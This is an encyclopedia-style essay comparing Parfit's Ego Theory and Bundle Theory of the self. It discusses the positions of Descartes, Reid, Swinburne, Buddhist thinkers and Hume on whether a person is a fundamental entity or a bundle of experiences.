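# Parfit's Ego Theory and Bundle Theory: whether a self is a fundamental entity or a pattern of experiences

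## What the two theories say

The Ego Theory and the Bundle Theory are rival accounts of what a person is. According to the Ego Theory, a person is a subject of experiences, a thing that has thoughts and sensations and exists in addition to them and to the brain and body. According to the Bundle Theory, there is no such additional thing, and a life is a long series of mental states and events held together by relations among them. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the contrast this form in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (1987), a short essay on patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres. Both theories are far older. Descartes held a version of the Ego Theory, and Parfit credits the Bundle Theory to the Buddha.

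The two theories can be read as competing explanations of two facts. The first is the unity of consciousness at a time. Parfit, at his desk, can see what he is typing and hear the wind outside his window. The seeing and the hearing occur together in one consciousness, whereas his seeing and a neighbour's hearing do not. The second fact is the unity of a whole life. A fall in childhood and a headache this morning can belong to the same life even though fifty years separate them.

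An Ego Theorist says that the seeing and the hearing go together because one subject is having both, and that the experiences of a lifetime go together because one subject has had them all. On Parfit's definition, only the continued existence of a particular Ego could explain a person's continued existence. In the best-known version, the Ego is a soul, a persisting and purely mental thing, but the theory does not require souls. The Ego could instead be a physical thing that physicists have not yet identified, so long as it is distinct from the brain and the rest of the body.

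The Bundle Theorist thinks this reverses the order of explanation. Mentioning a person cannot explain why a series of experiences is unified, because a person's existence already consists in the unity of such a series. Over a lifetime the links are causal, as when an experience leaves a later memory. Parfit compares each series to a bundle tied up with string. He explains unity at a single time differently. Someone who has just heard a bell strike three times can remember all three strokes in one act of memory. Similarly, he suggests, one state of awareness can take in both the fourth stroke and the sight of ravens flying past the bell-tower. That state is a further mental event, and we can describe it without positing a self that has it.

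The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised in 2025) separates phenomenal unity, where there is something it is like to have two experiences at once, from subject unity, where two experiences belong to the same subject. An Ego Theorist explains phenomenal unity by subject unity. The entry also separates theories that explain unity by one thing the experiences share from theories that explain it by relations between the experiences. Similarly, John and Mary might count as relatives because both belong to the Jackson family, or because an unbroken chain of parents and children connects them. The Ego Theory is of the first kind. Parfit's Bundle Theory also appeals to one shared thing, a single state of awareness. A Bundle Theorist can accept a unifying item of that sort because it is not a subject that owns the experiences.

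### Self, person and subject

Writers on these questions use the words "person" and "self" loosely. John Locke, who made both common terms in philosophy in the seventeenth century, applied them to a being that can reflect on its own mind. Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self* (2024) explains that Locke used "self" when describing such a being from its own point of view, and "person" when describing it as a member of the public world of law and morality. "Person" can now also mean a human being, or a legal entity such as a company. "Self" can mean the whole of what someone is, the part of their character they care about most, a little controller inside the head, or a mental picture of oneself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions a scholarly exchange at the end of the twentieth century that involved roughly 26 notions of the self, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's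 *Personal Identity* avoids the word.

In the dispute between the Ego and Bundle Theories, "self" means the thing that one is. "Subject" means only whatever has an experience, and a Bundle Theorist can accept the word. Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, grants that experiences have subjects and takes the dispute to be about what kind of entity a subject is.

### What it means to exist separately

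The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid protested that he was not thought, action or feeling, but something that thinks, acts and feels. Parfit calls an outright denial of persons absurd, and agrees with Reid that he is a person and not a series of events. But he takes this to be a fact about language, about how people ascribe thoughts to thinkers. He denies that a person is a "separately existing" thing, distinct from a brain, a body, and mental states and events.

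Something can be real, and distinct from its ingredients, without existing separately from them. Parfit illustrates this with statues and nations in a later essay, *The Unimportance of Identity*. Melting down a bronze statue destroys the statue but leaves the lump of bronze, so the two are not the same thing. Yet the statue does not exist apart from the bronze. France is not the same thing as its present citizens or its territory, but its existence consists in people living together in certain ways on that territory. Someone who knew everything those people had done and said would know the facts of French history. Parfit also gives the example of a walker who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learns that this makes them a copse. The walker has learned something about English but, except trivially, nothing about the trees.

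On the Bundle Theory, persons are like nations in that they can't exist without what makes them up. Nobody can suppose that France might continue to exist without any people or land. But it would make sense to suppose that an Ego might continue to exist after losing all causal connection with a body.

Asking whether a self is fundamental raises the same issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fundamentality* (2018) distinguishes two ways philosophers use the word. Some use it for things that do not depend on anything else, and others for a complete basis, the things on which all the rest depends. An Ego need not be completely independent, since most Ego Theorists would still accept a soul that God created and sustains. It only has to be independent of brains, bodies and experiences, so that a list of all of those would leave it out. A nation is not fundamental in either sense. It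 depends on people, who could exist without nations, and a list that covered the people, what they do and where they live would not need a separate entry for the nation.

Parfit had to revise his own version of the inventory test. In 1984 he claimed that one could describe reality completely without saying that persons exist, but in 1999 he withdrew this claim, persuaded by an objection from the philosopher Quassim Cassam. Cassam pointed out that people have thoughts about themselves, and that nobody can give the full content of such a thought without saying whom it is about. Parfit did not think this objection did serious damage to his view. To report the thought "that is my audio system", one must likewise say which system the thinker has in mind, yet no one infers that an audio system is anything more than components working together. He still held that an inventory need not list persons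 separately, and the comparison with the audio system seems enough to defend that claim.

### Being the same person

"The same" has two meanings, and the debate about the self depends on keeping them separate. Two white billiard balls may be exactly similar, which philosophers call qualitative identity, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer similar to what it was, but it is still one and the same ball, which philosophers call numerical identity. Someone who says "since her accident, she is no longer the same person" uses both meanings, because the point is that one and the same woman has changed in character. People who wonder whether they will be alive next year are asking about numerical identity, and a person can survive a great change of character. A machine that recorded the state of every cell in someone's body and built a perfect copy would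 produce a person exactly similar to the original, whom Parfit calls a Replica. Whether the Replica would also be the original person is a separate question.

On the Bundle Theory, numerical identity over time has to consist in relations between earlier and later events. Parfit defines two psychological relations. One is psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as a memory of yesterday's dinner, an intention formed on Monday and carried out on Tuesday, or a belief or character trait that persists. It comes in degrees, since there may be thousands of such links between two days or only one. Connectedness is strong when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual life. Sauchelli, in *Personal identity*, an introduction to this part of Parfit's work, points out that this threshold is a stipulation and that nothing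 important depends on the exact fraction.

Identity cannot consist in strong connectedness, because identity is transitive (if A is B, and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not. A woman of seventy may be strongly connected to herself yesterday, and she in turn to herself the day before, yet have almost no direct connections to herself at seven. Parfit therefore defines psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The woman is continuous with the girl because she was strongly connected to herself from each day to the next.

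Relation R is Parfit's label for connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause. The cause is normally the survival of a brain. A Replica's apparent memories would instead come from the recording and transmission of information, but Parfit argues that any cause will do for what matters in survival. Relation R also differs from identity, because one person could in principle stand in Relation R to two later people but could not be identical to both.

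### The vocabulary of 1984 and of 1987

The names "Ego Theory" and "Bundle Theory" come from Parfit's 1987 essay. His 1984 book used "Reductionism" and "Non-Reductionism" instead, and he continued to use "Reductionist" in later work, including *A Response* (1987), his reply to the philosopher Grant Gillett. Reductionists about persons hold that the fact of a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts about bodies and experiences, and Non-Reductionists deny this. The two pairs of names overlap but don't match exactly, partly because Parfit later split Reductionism into three versions.

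| Position | Name in 1984 or later | Name in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| A separately existing thing, such as a soul, has the experiences | Non-Reductionism | Ego Theory |
| There is no such thing, yet identity does not consist in physical or psychological continuity | Non-Reductionism (the Further Fact View) | none |
| A person is distinct from a body and a series of experiences, but consists in them | Constitutive Reductionism | Bundle Theory |
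| A person just is a body | Identifying Reductionism | none |
| There are no persons, only bodies, brains and experiences | Eliminative Reductionism | Bundle Theory, taken as a flat denial |

Parfit's own view is the third in the table, though he is less clear about this in 1987 than later. In the 1987 essay he says that, in a sense, the number of persons in a split-brain case is "none", and he illustrates the Bundle Theory with a Buddhist text that calls the individual only a conventional name for a set of elements. In *The Unimportance of Identity* he quotes the same text as an example of the Eliminative view, which he thinks puts the point poorly. He agrees that there were never any witches, only persecuted women, but thinks we should admit that there are nations and persons. The milder reading, on which persons exist, makes the Bundle Theory easier to defend and fits his concession to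 Reid.

The fourth position shows that someone can reject Egos without being a Bundle Theorist in any ordinary sense. Parfit counts Bernard Williams and Judith Thomson among the Reductionists, but they held that each of us is a human body, so for them the owner of an experience is a familiar object, the body.

### What most people believe without noticing

Parfit thinks the dispute is about more than whether souls exist, which many readers would consider a settled question. He thinks this because most people, in his view, hold beliefs about their own survival that only something like the Ego Theory could justify.

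The first is that identity is a further fact, beyond physical or psychological continuity. In Parfit's illustration, he commits a crime, a machine makes a Replica of him, and a judge sentences the Replica, called Backup, to life in prison. Backup has Parfit's character and apparent memories of his life. Most people would still call the sentence outrageous, and their reason would be that Backup is not Parfit. They treat this as a separate and more important fact than the unusual cause of Backup's memories, and they think guilt depends on it.

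People also believe that identity is always determinate. Suppose surgeons are about to replace a large part of a patient's brain and body, and whoever wakes up tomorrow will be in pain. The patient may have no idea whether that person will be him, but he will feel sure that the answer is either yes or no. People don't insist on such an answer about clubs. If a club stops meeting, and years later some people start one with the same name and rules, one can ask whether they have revived the old club or founded another just like it. Parfit calls this an empty question if no rule settles it. Both answers describe the same events, so a person who knows who met, when and under what rules has nothing left to find out.

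The last of these beliefs is that identity is what matters. On this view, I have a special reason to dread tomorrow's pain because the person in pain will be me, and no amount of resemblance or continuity could replace that.

The evidence on how many people think this way is mixed. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, cite several studies in which people judged that a partly altered self would partly survive, which counts against the claim that everyone takes survival to be all or nothing. But people in such experiments may be thinking of similarity rather than numerical identity. *One but not the same* reports two pre-registered studies that support this worry for a group of earlier experiments. When the researchers described the cases with ordinary names and pronouns, the differences those experiments had tested no longer showed any effect on judgments of identity.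 Parfit's claim that most of us hold these beliefs is therefore less secure than his description of the beliefs, which many readers will recognise when they try the examples.

A person can stop believing in souls and still keep all of these beliefs. Parfit thinks most educated people are in this position, and that it is unstable. He argues that identity could be determinate in every conceivable case only if each person's existence involved some simple, indivisible thing like a Cartesian Ego, and that no such things exist. He and other philosophers who reject souls disagree about the first premise. Sauchelli notes that Williams thought people are bodies, yet could not conceive of a case in which it would be indeterminate whether he himself survived.

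## The case for a fundamental self

Descartes gave the Ego Theory its classic form in the *Meditations* of 1641. He set out to doubt everything he could and found that he could not doubt his own existence, because doubting is a kind of thinking and he was the one doing it. This leaves open what kind of thing he is, since he might still be a body that thinks. In the *Sixth Meditation*, he gives two arguments that he is not.

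Descartes argued that if he could clearly and distinctly understand one thing without another, God could create the one without the other, and that things that can exist apart are two things even if nothing ever separates them. He had a clear idea of himself as something that thinks and takes up no space, and of a body as something that takes up space and does not think. He concluded that he and his body were two things, and that he could exist without it. He also thought that mind and body were closely intermingled, because a person with an injured foot feels pain and doesn't just observe the damage, as a sailor observes damage to a ship, but he still counted them as two things. The weak step in the argument is from a clear idea to a real possibility. A person who knows no chemistry can think clearly about water without thinking about hydrogen, but it doesn't follow that water could exist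 without hydrogen.

The other argument starts from the fact that we can divide any body, at least in thought. When Descartes considers himself as a thinking thing, he can find no parts to divide. He argues that losing a foot would take nothing away from his mind, and that willing, understanding and perceiving are not parts of his mind, because the same mind does all three. He thought this argument was enough by itself to show that minds are not bodies. Rozemond (2016), in *Divisibility*, notes that he never uses the word "simple", though it is tempting to read him as claiming that the mind is simple.

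Kant objected in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that people who argue this way confuse the thought of oneself with the thing one is thinking of. The thought "I" has no parts because it has almost no content. It refers to something that thinks, without describing that thing any further, much as a single dot on a map can stand for a city with dozens of districts. Kant added that even a simple subject need not be immaterial, since we know matter only as it appears to us, and whatever underlies the appearance could be simple. That remark depends on Kant's philosophy of matter, but his objection about the thought "I" does not. The objection seems right, because we can have parts that introspection doesn't reveal, such as the two hemispheres of the brain.

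### Strict identity

Locke proposed that consciousness of the past makes a person the same over time, even if the substance that does the thinking changes. Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), objected that this treats persons like trees. A man who swears that the same tree has stood in a field for fifty years means that it is the same for the purposes of property and ordinary life. If the tree has none of its original particles left, it is the same only in what Butler calls a loose and popular sense. He held that persons are the same in a strict sense, which rules out any change of substance. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the distinction in the twentieth century to defend the same conclusion.

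Besides accusing Locke of arguing in a circle, Butler argued that only a being, not a quality or an abstract idea, can act or be happy or miserable. So whatever suffered last year was a being, and if it is still alive, it is the one that suffered, whether or not it remembers. He took the alternative to be a self that continually ends and gives way to another like it. On that view, a person today would have no more stake in the happiness of tomorrow's self than in a stranger's. Butler thought stating this consequence was enough to refute the view, since no sane person neglects his health on the ground that somebody else will have his body tomorrow. But the consequence follows only if strict identity is what gives people a stake in their future. Parfit denies this and thinks that Relation R gives them one.

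The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the same contrast between persons and other things half a century later. Reid's *Identity*, a chapter of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), considers a regiment that outlives all its soldiers and a warship whose crew have replaced every sail and timber. People still call them the same regiment and the same ship for convenience. How much change such things allow is a matter of degree, and many questions about their identity are questions about words. Parfit could agree with all of this, since it is close to his own account of clubs. But Reid thought that a person's identity has no degrees, because a person has no parts.

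Reid gives two arguments for a fundamental self. The first is that if an arm were part of a person, then after an amputation the arm would have a right to some of his estate and would owe some of his debts. This argument is weak, since a wheel removed from a car has no claim to part of the car's insurance, yet it was part of the car. His second argument, which is better, is that identity requires uninterrupted existence, and thoughts and feelings do not last. The pain someone feels today is not the very pain he felt yesterday, however similar. So if a person does last, he cannot be any of his thoughts or feelings. He must be the thing that has them, and that thing must be related to all of them in the same way. This shows that a person is not a single thought, but a person's life might still be a series of thoughts, since a series can last longer than its members, as a conversation lasts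 longer than any sentence in it.

Reid considers the objection that he may only be imagining a permanent self. His evidence is memory. He remembers a conversation with a Dr Stewart twenty years earlier as one in which he himself took part. If that is right, he existed then and has existed ever since. He does not think remembering makes him the same person, since he would have taken part even if he had forgotten it. He also thinks nobody could reason without believing in their own continued existence, because an argument takes time, and a person who has reached the fourth step relies on having already accepted the first three.

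### The relay race

Locke and Kant both noticed that memory could mislead us about whether the same thinking substance has persisted. Suppose that such substances exist and that one can pass its memories to another. Kant compares them to elastic balls. When one ball strikes another head-on, it can transfer all its motion to the second, which can transfer it to a third. A series of substances might transfer their mental states in the same way, each adding its own. The last would be aware of the whole history as its own past, although it had only just taken over. Kant thought that consciousness could never establish that there is a permanent subject. He did not conclude that there is none, and he thought the idea remained useful for practical purposes.

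Parfit restates the objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where memories pass from one ego to the next like the baton in a relay race. He adds a case that makes the handover easy to imagine. A machine on Earth records the state of all his cells, and another on Mars makes his Replica while Parfit remains on Earth. Just before pressing the button, Parfit thinks "Snow is falling". A few minutes later the Replica wakes up on Mars, seems to remember having just had that thought, and continues, "So it must be cold." The Replica believes that he had both thoughts. He is wrong, but his state of mind is exactly like that of someone who did have both. According to Parfit, all any of us is ever aware of is this continuity between our thoughts, and not an ego that persists through them.

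The example also weakens Reid's point about reasoning. The Replica's inference is as good as anyone's, although he wrongly thinks he began it. A reasoner may need access to the earlier steps, and may even need to regard them as his own, but the reasoning works whether or not one thinker carried out every step.

Butler argued that if we might be deceived about our identity, we might equally be deceived at the end of any proof, because following a proof also relies on memory. To doubt memory about ourselves would be to doubt it everywhere. But the Replica's apparent memory is right about what somebody thought and wrong only about who thought it. Someone could therefore trust memory about past events, including the steps of a proof, and suspend judgment on whether a single ego was present throughout.

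A defender of egos could reply that an occasional illusion doesn't discredit ordinary cases. A hologram might make someone believe there is a table in an empty room, but people still see real tables. However, a person who suspects a hologram can try to touch the table. No comparable test exists for egos, because a person's memories and brain would be the same whether they had a single ego or a succession of them.

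Some Ego Theorists believe they are directly aware of a persisting subject in all of their experiences. Parfit admits that he can't argue them out of this. He can only report that he is not aware of being such a thing, and assume that he is not unusual. If introspection is no help, he thinks, we need some other reason to believe in egos. He treats egos like water-nymphs and unicorns, which we reject because we have no reason to believe in them. He does not claim that something undetectable could not exist, or that talk of it is meaningless.

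### Knowing everything except who

Modern defenders of souls hold a view called substance dualism. In *Are We Bodies or Souls?*, a review of a 2019 book by the British philosopher Richard Swinburne, Bailey, Han and Sng write that this view was unfashionable twenty years earlier and now has an increasingly diverse and distinguished following. Swinburne (2009), in *Substance Dualism*, offers another reason to accept it, based on what a person could fail to know.

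Swinburne defines a substance as a component of the world, such as a table or a person, and an event as a substance having some property at some time. The history of the world is the sum of all events, so knowing it requires knowing who had a toothache as well as that a toothache occurred. Swinburne argues that we could know everything else and still not know who had an experience. In his first case, two people each receive half of one brain. Another case makes the same point with only one survivor. A patient has a disease in the right hemisphere of his brain, and surgeons replace that hemisphere with one from his identical twin or a clone. The disease then spreads to the left hemisphere, and they replace that too. Someone wakes up after the second operation, but it is unclear whether that person is the patient.

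The argument has five steps:

1. A person could know what had happened to every atom of the patient's body, and everything about the mental life of whoever wakes up, and still not know whether the patient had survived.
2. Whether he survived is not a matter of definition, so there is some truth that this person does not know.
3. The missing truth is about which substance has the thoughts and feelings of the one who wakes up.
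4. A substance continues to exist only if its parts do, or if new parts gradually replace them.
5. Since the fate of his physical parts does not settle whether the patient survived, he must also have a non-physical part, and its fate must settle the question.

Swinburne calls this part the soul. In the transplant case, the patient could have survived even with all of his original brain gone, so Swinburne concludes that no particular piece of matter is necessary for survival. He accepts that if the new right hemisphere works alongside the old left one for long enough, say two minutes, this might be evidence that the patient survives, or even physically necessary for his survival. But he finds it absurd that survival could consist in two minutes of contact rather than one.

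Many readers will agree that they wouldn't know whether the patient had survived. A Bundle Theorist can agree too, and explain that there is nothing further to know. The argument therefore depends on the claim that survival is not a matter of definition. Swinburne treats this as obvious. He says that someone who hopes to survive an operation hopes that the person who wakes up will be him, even if that person remembers little of his life. Parfit agrees that most people believe this but thinks they are mistaken, so the strength of their conviction cannot settle whether Swinburne or Parfit is right.

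The German philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin has tried to explain the conviction. When someone wonders whether a future person will be her, she understands one possibility as her feeling that person's pain and the other as someone else feeling it. She can understand this difference without having any criterion of identity in mind. Nida-Rümelin concludes that the possibilities really differ even when they match in every bodily and psychological detail, and that a subject cannot just be a body. Her account makes the conviction more precise. But the Replica in Parfit's story would also find it easy to think of the first half of his inference as something he himself had thought, and he would be wrong. Being able to picture an experience from the inside does not show that there is a deep fact about whose it is.

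In *No Work for a Theory of Personal Identity*, Schwenkler (2021) questions whether Swinburne should rely so heavily on imaginary operations. He also questions whether philosophers need a substantial theory, dualist or not, of what a person's continued existence involves.

### A further fact without a soul

Someone could accept most of Swinburne's argument without believing in souls. Parfit calls this position the Further Fact View, since it treats a person's identity as simply a further truth about him. The view rejects Swinburne's claim that a person can continue to exist only if his parts do, or if new parts gradually replace them, because a basic identity doesn't have to be explained by any part.

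This avoids a difficulty for Swinburne. Suppose the patient's family were told that a certain soul now had the patient's memories and character. They could still ask whether it was the same soul as before. Swinburne would say that whether it is the same soul is a basic fact, which neither memories nor character could settle. But then he has explained the person's identity by the identity of a soul, which itself has no explanation, and a believer in the Further Fact View can ask why he didn't treat the person's identity as basic instead.

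Accepting a further truth about identity without accepting a soul leaves it unclear what that truth is about. On this view, two courses of events could involve exactly the same bodies and experiences, and nothing else, yet differ in who survived. Parfit thinks no one can coherently claim this. He argues that if we are not separately existing entities, our identity must consist in physical and psychological continuity. Swinburne also thinks the middle position is unstable, but he concludes that we have souls.

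In a related proposal, the philosopher Geoffrey Madell appeals to a special property instead of a subject. As Parfit reports it, Madell suggests that an experience is mine because it has the property of being mine, and that there is a different property of this kind for every person who ever lives. Parfit thinks these properties are unnecessary. Two exactly similar pains can be distinct because they occur in different lives, just as two exactly similar physical objects can be distinct because they are in different places.

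### Fundamental properties and their bearers

Another argument for an Ego does not rely on puzzle cases about survival. Cutter sketches it in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* to explain why he tentatively prefers souls to other forms of dualism. It starts from the claim, which physicalists reject, that facts about what experiences are like do not reduce to physical facts. If so, being in pain is a fundamental property. Cutter finds it natural to suppose that fundamental properties belong to fundamental things. A balloon, by analogy, has an electric charge only because particles in it are charged. A brain or a human animal consists of trillions of particles, so it is a poor candidate for a fundamental thing, and an immaterial subject without parts is a better one.

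One might answer that a person is conscious in the way a balloon is charged, because something else is conscious in the first place. Cutter quotes Chisholm's reply that "there is no other thing that is doing my feeling sad for me." The reply is appealing, but Cutter does not regard it as beyond question. He thinks that believers in souls should be open to saying that a human being is conscious only because one part, the immaterial subject, is.

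Some philosophers who argue along these lines do not conclude that the self is a Cartesian soul. Chisholm took seriously the idea that each of us is a microscopic piece of matter somewhere in the brain. This would be a physical Ego, which Parfit's definition allows. The British philosopher E. J. Lowe held that a self is simple and not identical to its body or any part of it, but can still have a height and a weight.

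Some dualists resist the conclusion. On what Cutter calls the dual-aspect theory, experience is irreducible, but the thing that has it is an ordinary physical organism. Defenders of this theory must deny that fundamental properties need fundamental bearers. That principle is plausible for charge, but physics gives us no similar examples of properties like pain, so they can reasonably ask why it should hold for such properties. The argument also establishes less than Descartes or Reid wanted. It would show that each experience has a fundamental subject, but a series of short-lived subjects would satisfy it as well as one lasting subject.

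### Egos without features

Some believers in egos accept that one ego could replace another without a trace, a position Parfit calls the Featureless Cartesian View. If it is true, a reader might cease to exist halfway down a page, and a new person with all the reader's memories and character might finish it. No one would notice, including the new person. We could not say that this was unlikely, because nothing would count as evidence of how often it happens.

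Parfit takes a still stranger consequence of the Featureless View from Bernard Williams. On this view, history might have gone exactly as it did, except that Parfit was Napoleon and Napoleon was Parfit. In that history, a man with Napoleon's body, thoughts and ambitions still loses at Waterloo, and a man with Parfit's body and thoughts still writes *Reasons and Persons*, but the two egos have changed places.

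It is hard to say what this difference would consist of. Parfit generally resists the charge that Cartesian Egos are unintelligible, but he finds it more plausible here. Swinburne's definitions imply that the exchange would be a real difference, because the history of the world includes which substance has each property. Someone could avoid this result by tying each ego to a particular character and set of memories. But then the ego would always follow psychological continuity, and would no longer add anything to the account of who is who.

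### Evidence for egos

Parfit thinks we could have discovered evidence for egos, and he describes what it might have been. Suppose a Japanese woman claimed to remember life as a Celtic hunter and warrior in the Bronze Age. She remembers burying a bronze bracelet, in the shape of two fighting dragons, beside a particular megalith just before the battle that killed her. Archaeologists find the bracelet there, and their instruments show that nobody has disturbed the earth for at least two thousand years. Many of her other claims also check out. Now suppose that most people alive could do the same for some past life, and that no one could find another explanation of how they knew so much. If there was no physical continuity between the woman and the warrior, we might have to give up the belief that the brain carries memory. We might reasonably conclude that something purely mental had been involved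 in both lives, and that each of us is such a thing.

This would not show that the existence of an ego is all or nothing. Parfit suggests that studies of brain damage and mental illness could have supported this claim. Doctors might have found that every injury either left the patient fundamentally unaltered or produced a completely new person, with no psychological continuity. They might have looked for cases in between, or tried to produce them, and always failed.

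No one has made either discovery. Parfit thinks we have much evidence that psychological continuity depends on the brain and can hold to any degree. In a note, he grants that it would be too dogmatic to say there is no evidence on the other side. He cites C. D. Broad, a British philosopher interested in psychical research, who judged that the evidence was at most strong enough that we should not simply ignore a sane and serious person's claim to have better evidence of the same kind.

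The evidence of the bracelet would have made a non-physical carrier of memory likely, which alone would have been a remarkable discovery. But it would not have shown that the Celtic warrior and the Japanese woman were the same ego. According to the relay objection, his memories might have passed through a long series of egos before they reached her, and she would remember the bracelet just as clearly.

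The obvious reply is that egos need not be detectable. Swinburne answers the complaint that nobody could ever discover who had survived one of his operations by saying, "Humans are not omniscient." The dissertation *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* (2001) replies similarly to Parfit. It describes a case of replication in which no one, including the two people themselves, can tell the original from the copy, and argues that there would still be an important fact about which was which. It compares such facts to the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove from the standard axioms, but that some of them still think is either true or false.

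This is a good reply to people who deny that there can be facts beyond our reach, but Parfit doesn't deny this. He objects that we have no reason to believe in these particular facts, and our ignorance doesn't give us one. The mathematical comparison is less helpful than it looks, because mathematicians also disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite answer.

Ego Theorists can make a better case by appealing to simplicity. If there are egos at all, one ego that lasts a lifetime is a simpler hypothesis than thousands that each pass their memories to the next, and scientists often choose the simpler theory when two fit the observations. This seems a fair answer to the worry that we might all be replaced every few minutes. But simplicity also matters in choosing between one ego and none. If the brain and the relations among experiences already account for everything we observe,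 an ego is an extra entity, and its defenders need an argument such as Swinburne's or Cutter's to justify believing in it.

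## The case for the self as a bundle

Someone who rejects the Ego as an unnecessary entity still has to explain what a person is without it. A Buddhist dialogue, *The Questions of King Milinda*, explains this by comparing a person to a chariot. A king of Bactria asks a monk his name, and the monk replies that people call him Nagasena, but that this is only a name and there is no person to be found. The king objects that in that case nobody performs Nagasena's actions or bears responsibility for them, and "Nagasena" is an empty sound.

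Nagasena asks the king how he travelled to the meeting, and the king says he came in a chariot. Nagasena asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels, the framework, the ropes, the yoke or the spokes, and the king says no each time. Nagasena then accuses him of lying, because he claims to have come in a chariot but can't say what it is. In the translation reprinted in *Metaphysics*, an open university textbook, the king replies that people use the word "chariot" for something that has all these parts. Nagasena congratulates him and says that the name "Nagasena" works the same way.

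The parts also have to be connected. *Questions of Milinda*, a set of teaching notes on the dialogue, explains that the chariot is neither a single part, nor the sum of the parts, nor something other than the sum. A pile of wheels and planks could not have carried the king, but once a wheelwright has assembled them, nothing more is needed to make a chariot.

The chariot comparison shows that a sentence containing a name can be true without the name standing for an extra ingredient. It does not establish that persons are like chariots, so Buddhists also analyze what a person contains. Coseru's *Reasons and Conscious Persons* lists the elements, which Buddhists call the aggregates, as bodily, sensory, perceptual, dispositional and conscious. If someone finds no owner among these elements and has no reason to add one, then the chariot is a good model of a person.

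Parfit reports that Buddhists distinguish nominal from actual existence. A thing has nominal existence if it is merely a combination of other elements, and actual existence only if it exists by itself, as a separate element. By this standard a chariot has nominal existence, and so does each of its wheels. Mark Siderits, whose work Coseru discusses at length, continues the analysis from the chariot to its axle and linchpin, and then to their parts, until only things without parts remain.

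Buddhist philosophers call a sentence conventionally true if accepting it leads to successful practice, and ultimately true if it describes what is ultimately real. For Siderits, the king's statement "I came in a chariot" is still conventionally true. Siderits admits that many people will find the resulting list of ultimately real things implausibly short. He says the purpose is to help us see how everyone could be mistaken about "I", because the chariot and the "I" are each "a many masquerading as a one." A Bundle Theorist can accept this diagnosis and deny that there are Egos without also denying that wheels are ultimately real.

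Buddhists also disagreed about how much to deny. The Personalist school agreed that there is no lasting self, but held that persons are real and are neither identical to the aggregates nor different from them. They compared a person to a fire, which depends on its fuel but is not the fuel. The philosopher Vasubandhu replied that thoughts and feelings are not things we possess, and that people who think the aggregates form a person will soon believe in selves again. Coseru argues that Parfit, who says that persons exist and are thinkers and agents, is closer to the Personalists than to their critics. This seems half right. Parfit does accept that persons exist, but on Coseru's reading the Personalists gave persons causal powers that the aggregates lack, and Parfit does not.

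Parfit was impressed that Western writers who knew nothing of the Buddha had reached similar conclusions. He took this as a sign that the view is not specific to one culture and may be true. This is weak evidence, since people in many unconnected cultures have also believed in souls. He found more personal support in the Buddha's claim that the view is very hard, but not impossible, to believe. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had said that nobody could believe it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit writes that he can believe it, at least when he reflects on his arguments, and that his remaining doubts seem irrational to him. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, a Tibetan monastic community later began to add the book to its curriculum.

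### Hume's search for himself

The best-known Western version of the theory comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of personal identity*, Hume writes that some philosophers think we are always conscious of a self that is simple and stays the same. He objects that every real idea must come from some impression, by which he means a sensation or feeling. The idea of a lasting self would have to come from an impression that stayed constant throughout life. But pains, pleasures, griefs and joys come and go, so he concludes that we have no such idea.

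When he looks for a self, he writes, "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception." He finds heat or cold, light or shade, love or hatred, but never anything that has them. He concludes that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions", in constant movement. He says that when he is soundly asleep and has no perceptions, he can truly be said not to exist. He compares the mind to a theatre in which perceptions make their appearance, but warns that the comparison could mislead, because the mind is only the perceptions and has no stage on which they appear.

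The failed search is not strong evidence against Egos on its own. A photographer can look through all her pictures without finding the person who took them, and an Ego might likewise do the looking without ever finding itself. Hume's principle that every idea must be copied from an experience would rule this out for readers who accept it, but many ideas in science, such as that of an electron, do not seem to meet this condition.

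Hume's explanation of why people believe in a self is more persuasive. When we survey a series of closely related things, the mind moves along it so easily that it feels almost like looking at one unchanging object, so we call the series one thing. Then we notice that it has been changing, and to remove the contradiction we invent something hidden that does not change, such as a soul or a substance.

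Hume supports this with examples in which nobody believes in a hidden ingredient. Adding a mountain to a planet would not make us call it a different planet, although adding a few inches to a small object might. This suggests that our judgment depends on how noticeable the change is. If a brick parish church falls into ruin and the parishioners rebuild it in stone, in a modern style, they call it the same church, though the two buildings share only their relation to the parish. Hume thinks the identity we attribute to a mind is "fictitious" in the same way.

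Resemblance and causation produce this fiction. Memories resemble the remembered experiences, and perceptions cause one another, as when one thought leads to the next. Hume compares the mind to a republic, which can change its members, laws and even constitution while earlier citizens continue to give rise to later ones. Memory shows us this chain of causes, but the chain extends beyond what we remember. Hume asks who could say what he thought and did on 1 January 1715, 11 March 1719 or 3 August 1733. People who have forgotten those days do not conclude that they were different people then.

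### The doubt in the Appendix

Hume soon lost confidence in this account. According to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Hume added an Appendix to the work when he published its third book in November 1740. In the Appendix's passage on the self, reprinted in *Selections on Personal Identity*, he says he can neither give up nor reconcile two principles. The first is that all our distinct perceptions are distinct existences, and the second is that the mind never perceives any real connection among distinct existences.

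The confession is puzzling because the two principles do not contradict each other and, if anything, each makes the other easier to believe. They instead cast doubt on the claim that something joins our perceptions into one mind, though scholars disagree about how. *Hume’s Appendix Problem and Associative Connections* suggests that Hume came to think the associations between perceptions were too weak to justify his picture of the mind as a system of causes and effects, and that the problem troubled him until at least 1746. *Defending Hume’s Theory of Personal Identity and Discarding the Appendix* (2016) compares three other readings and recommends ignoring the Appendix and judging the theory by the main text.

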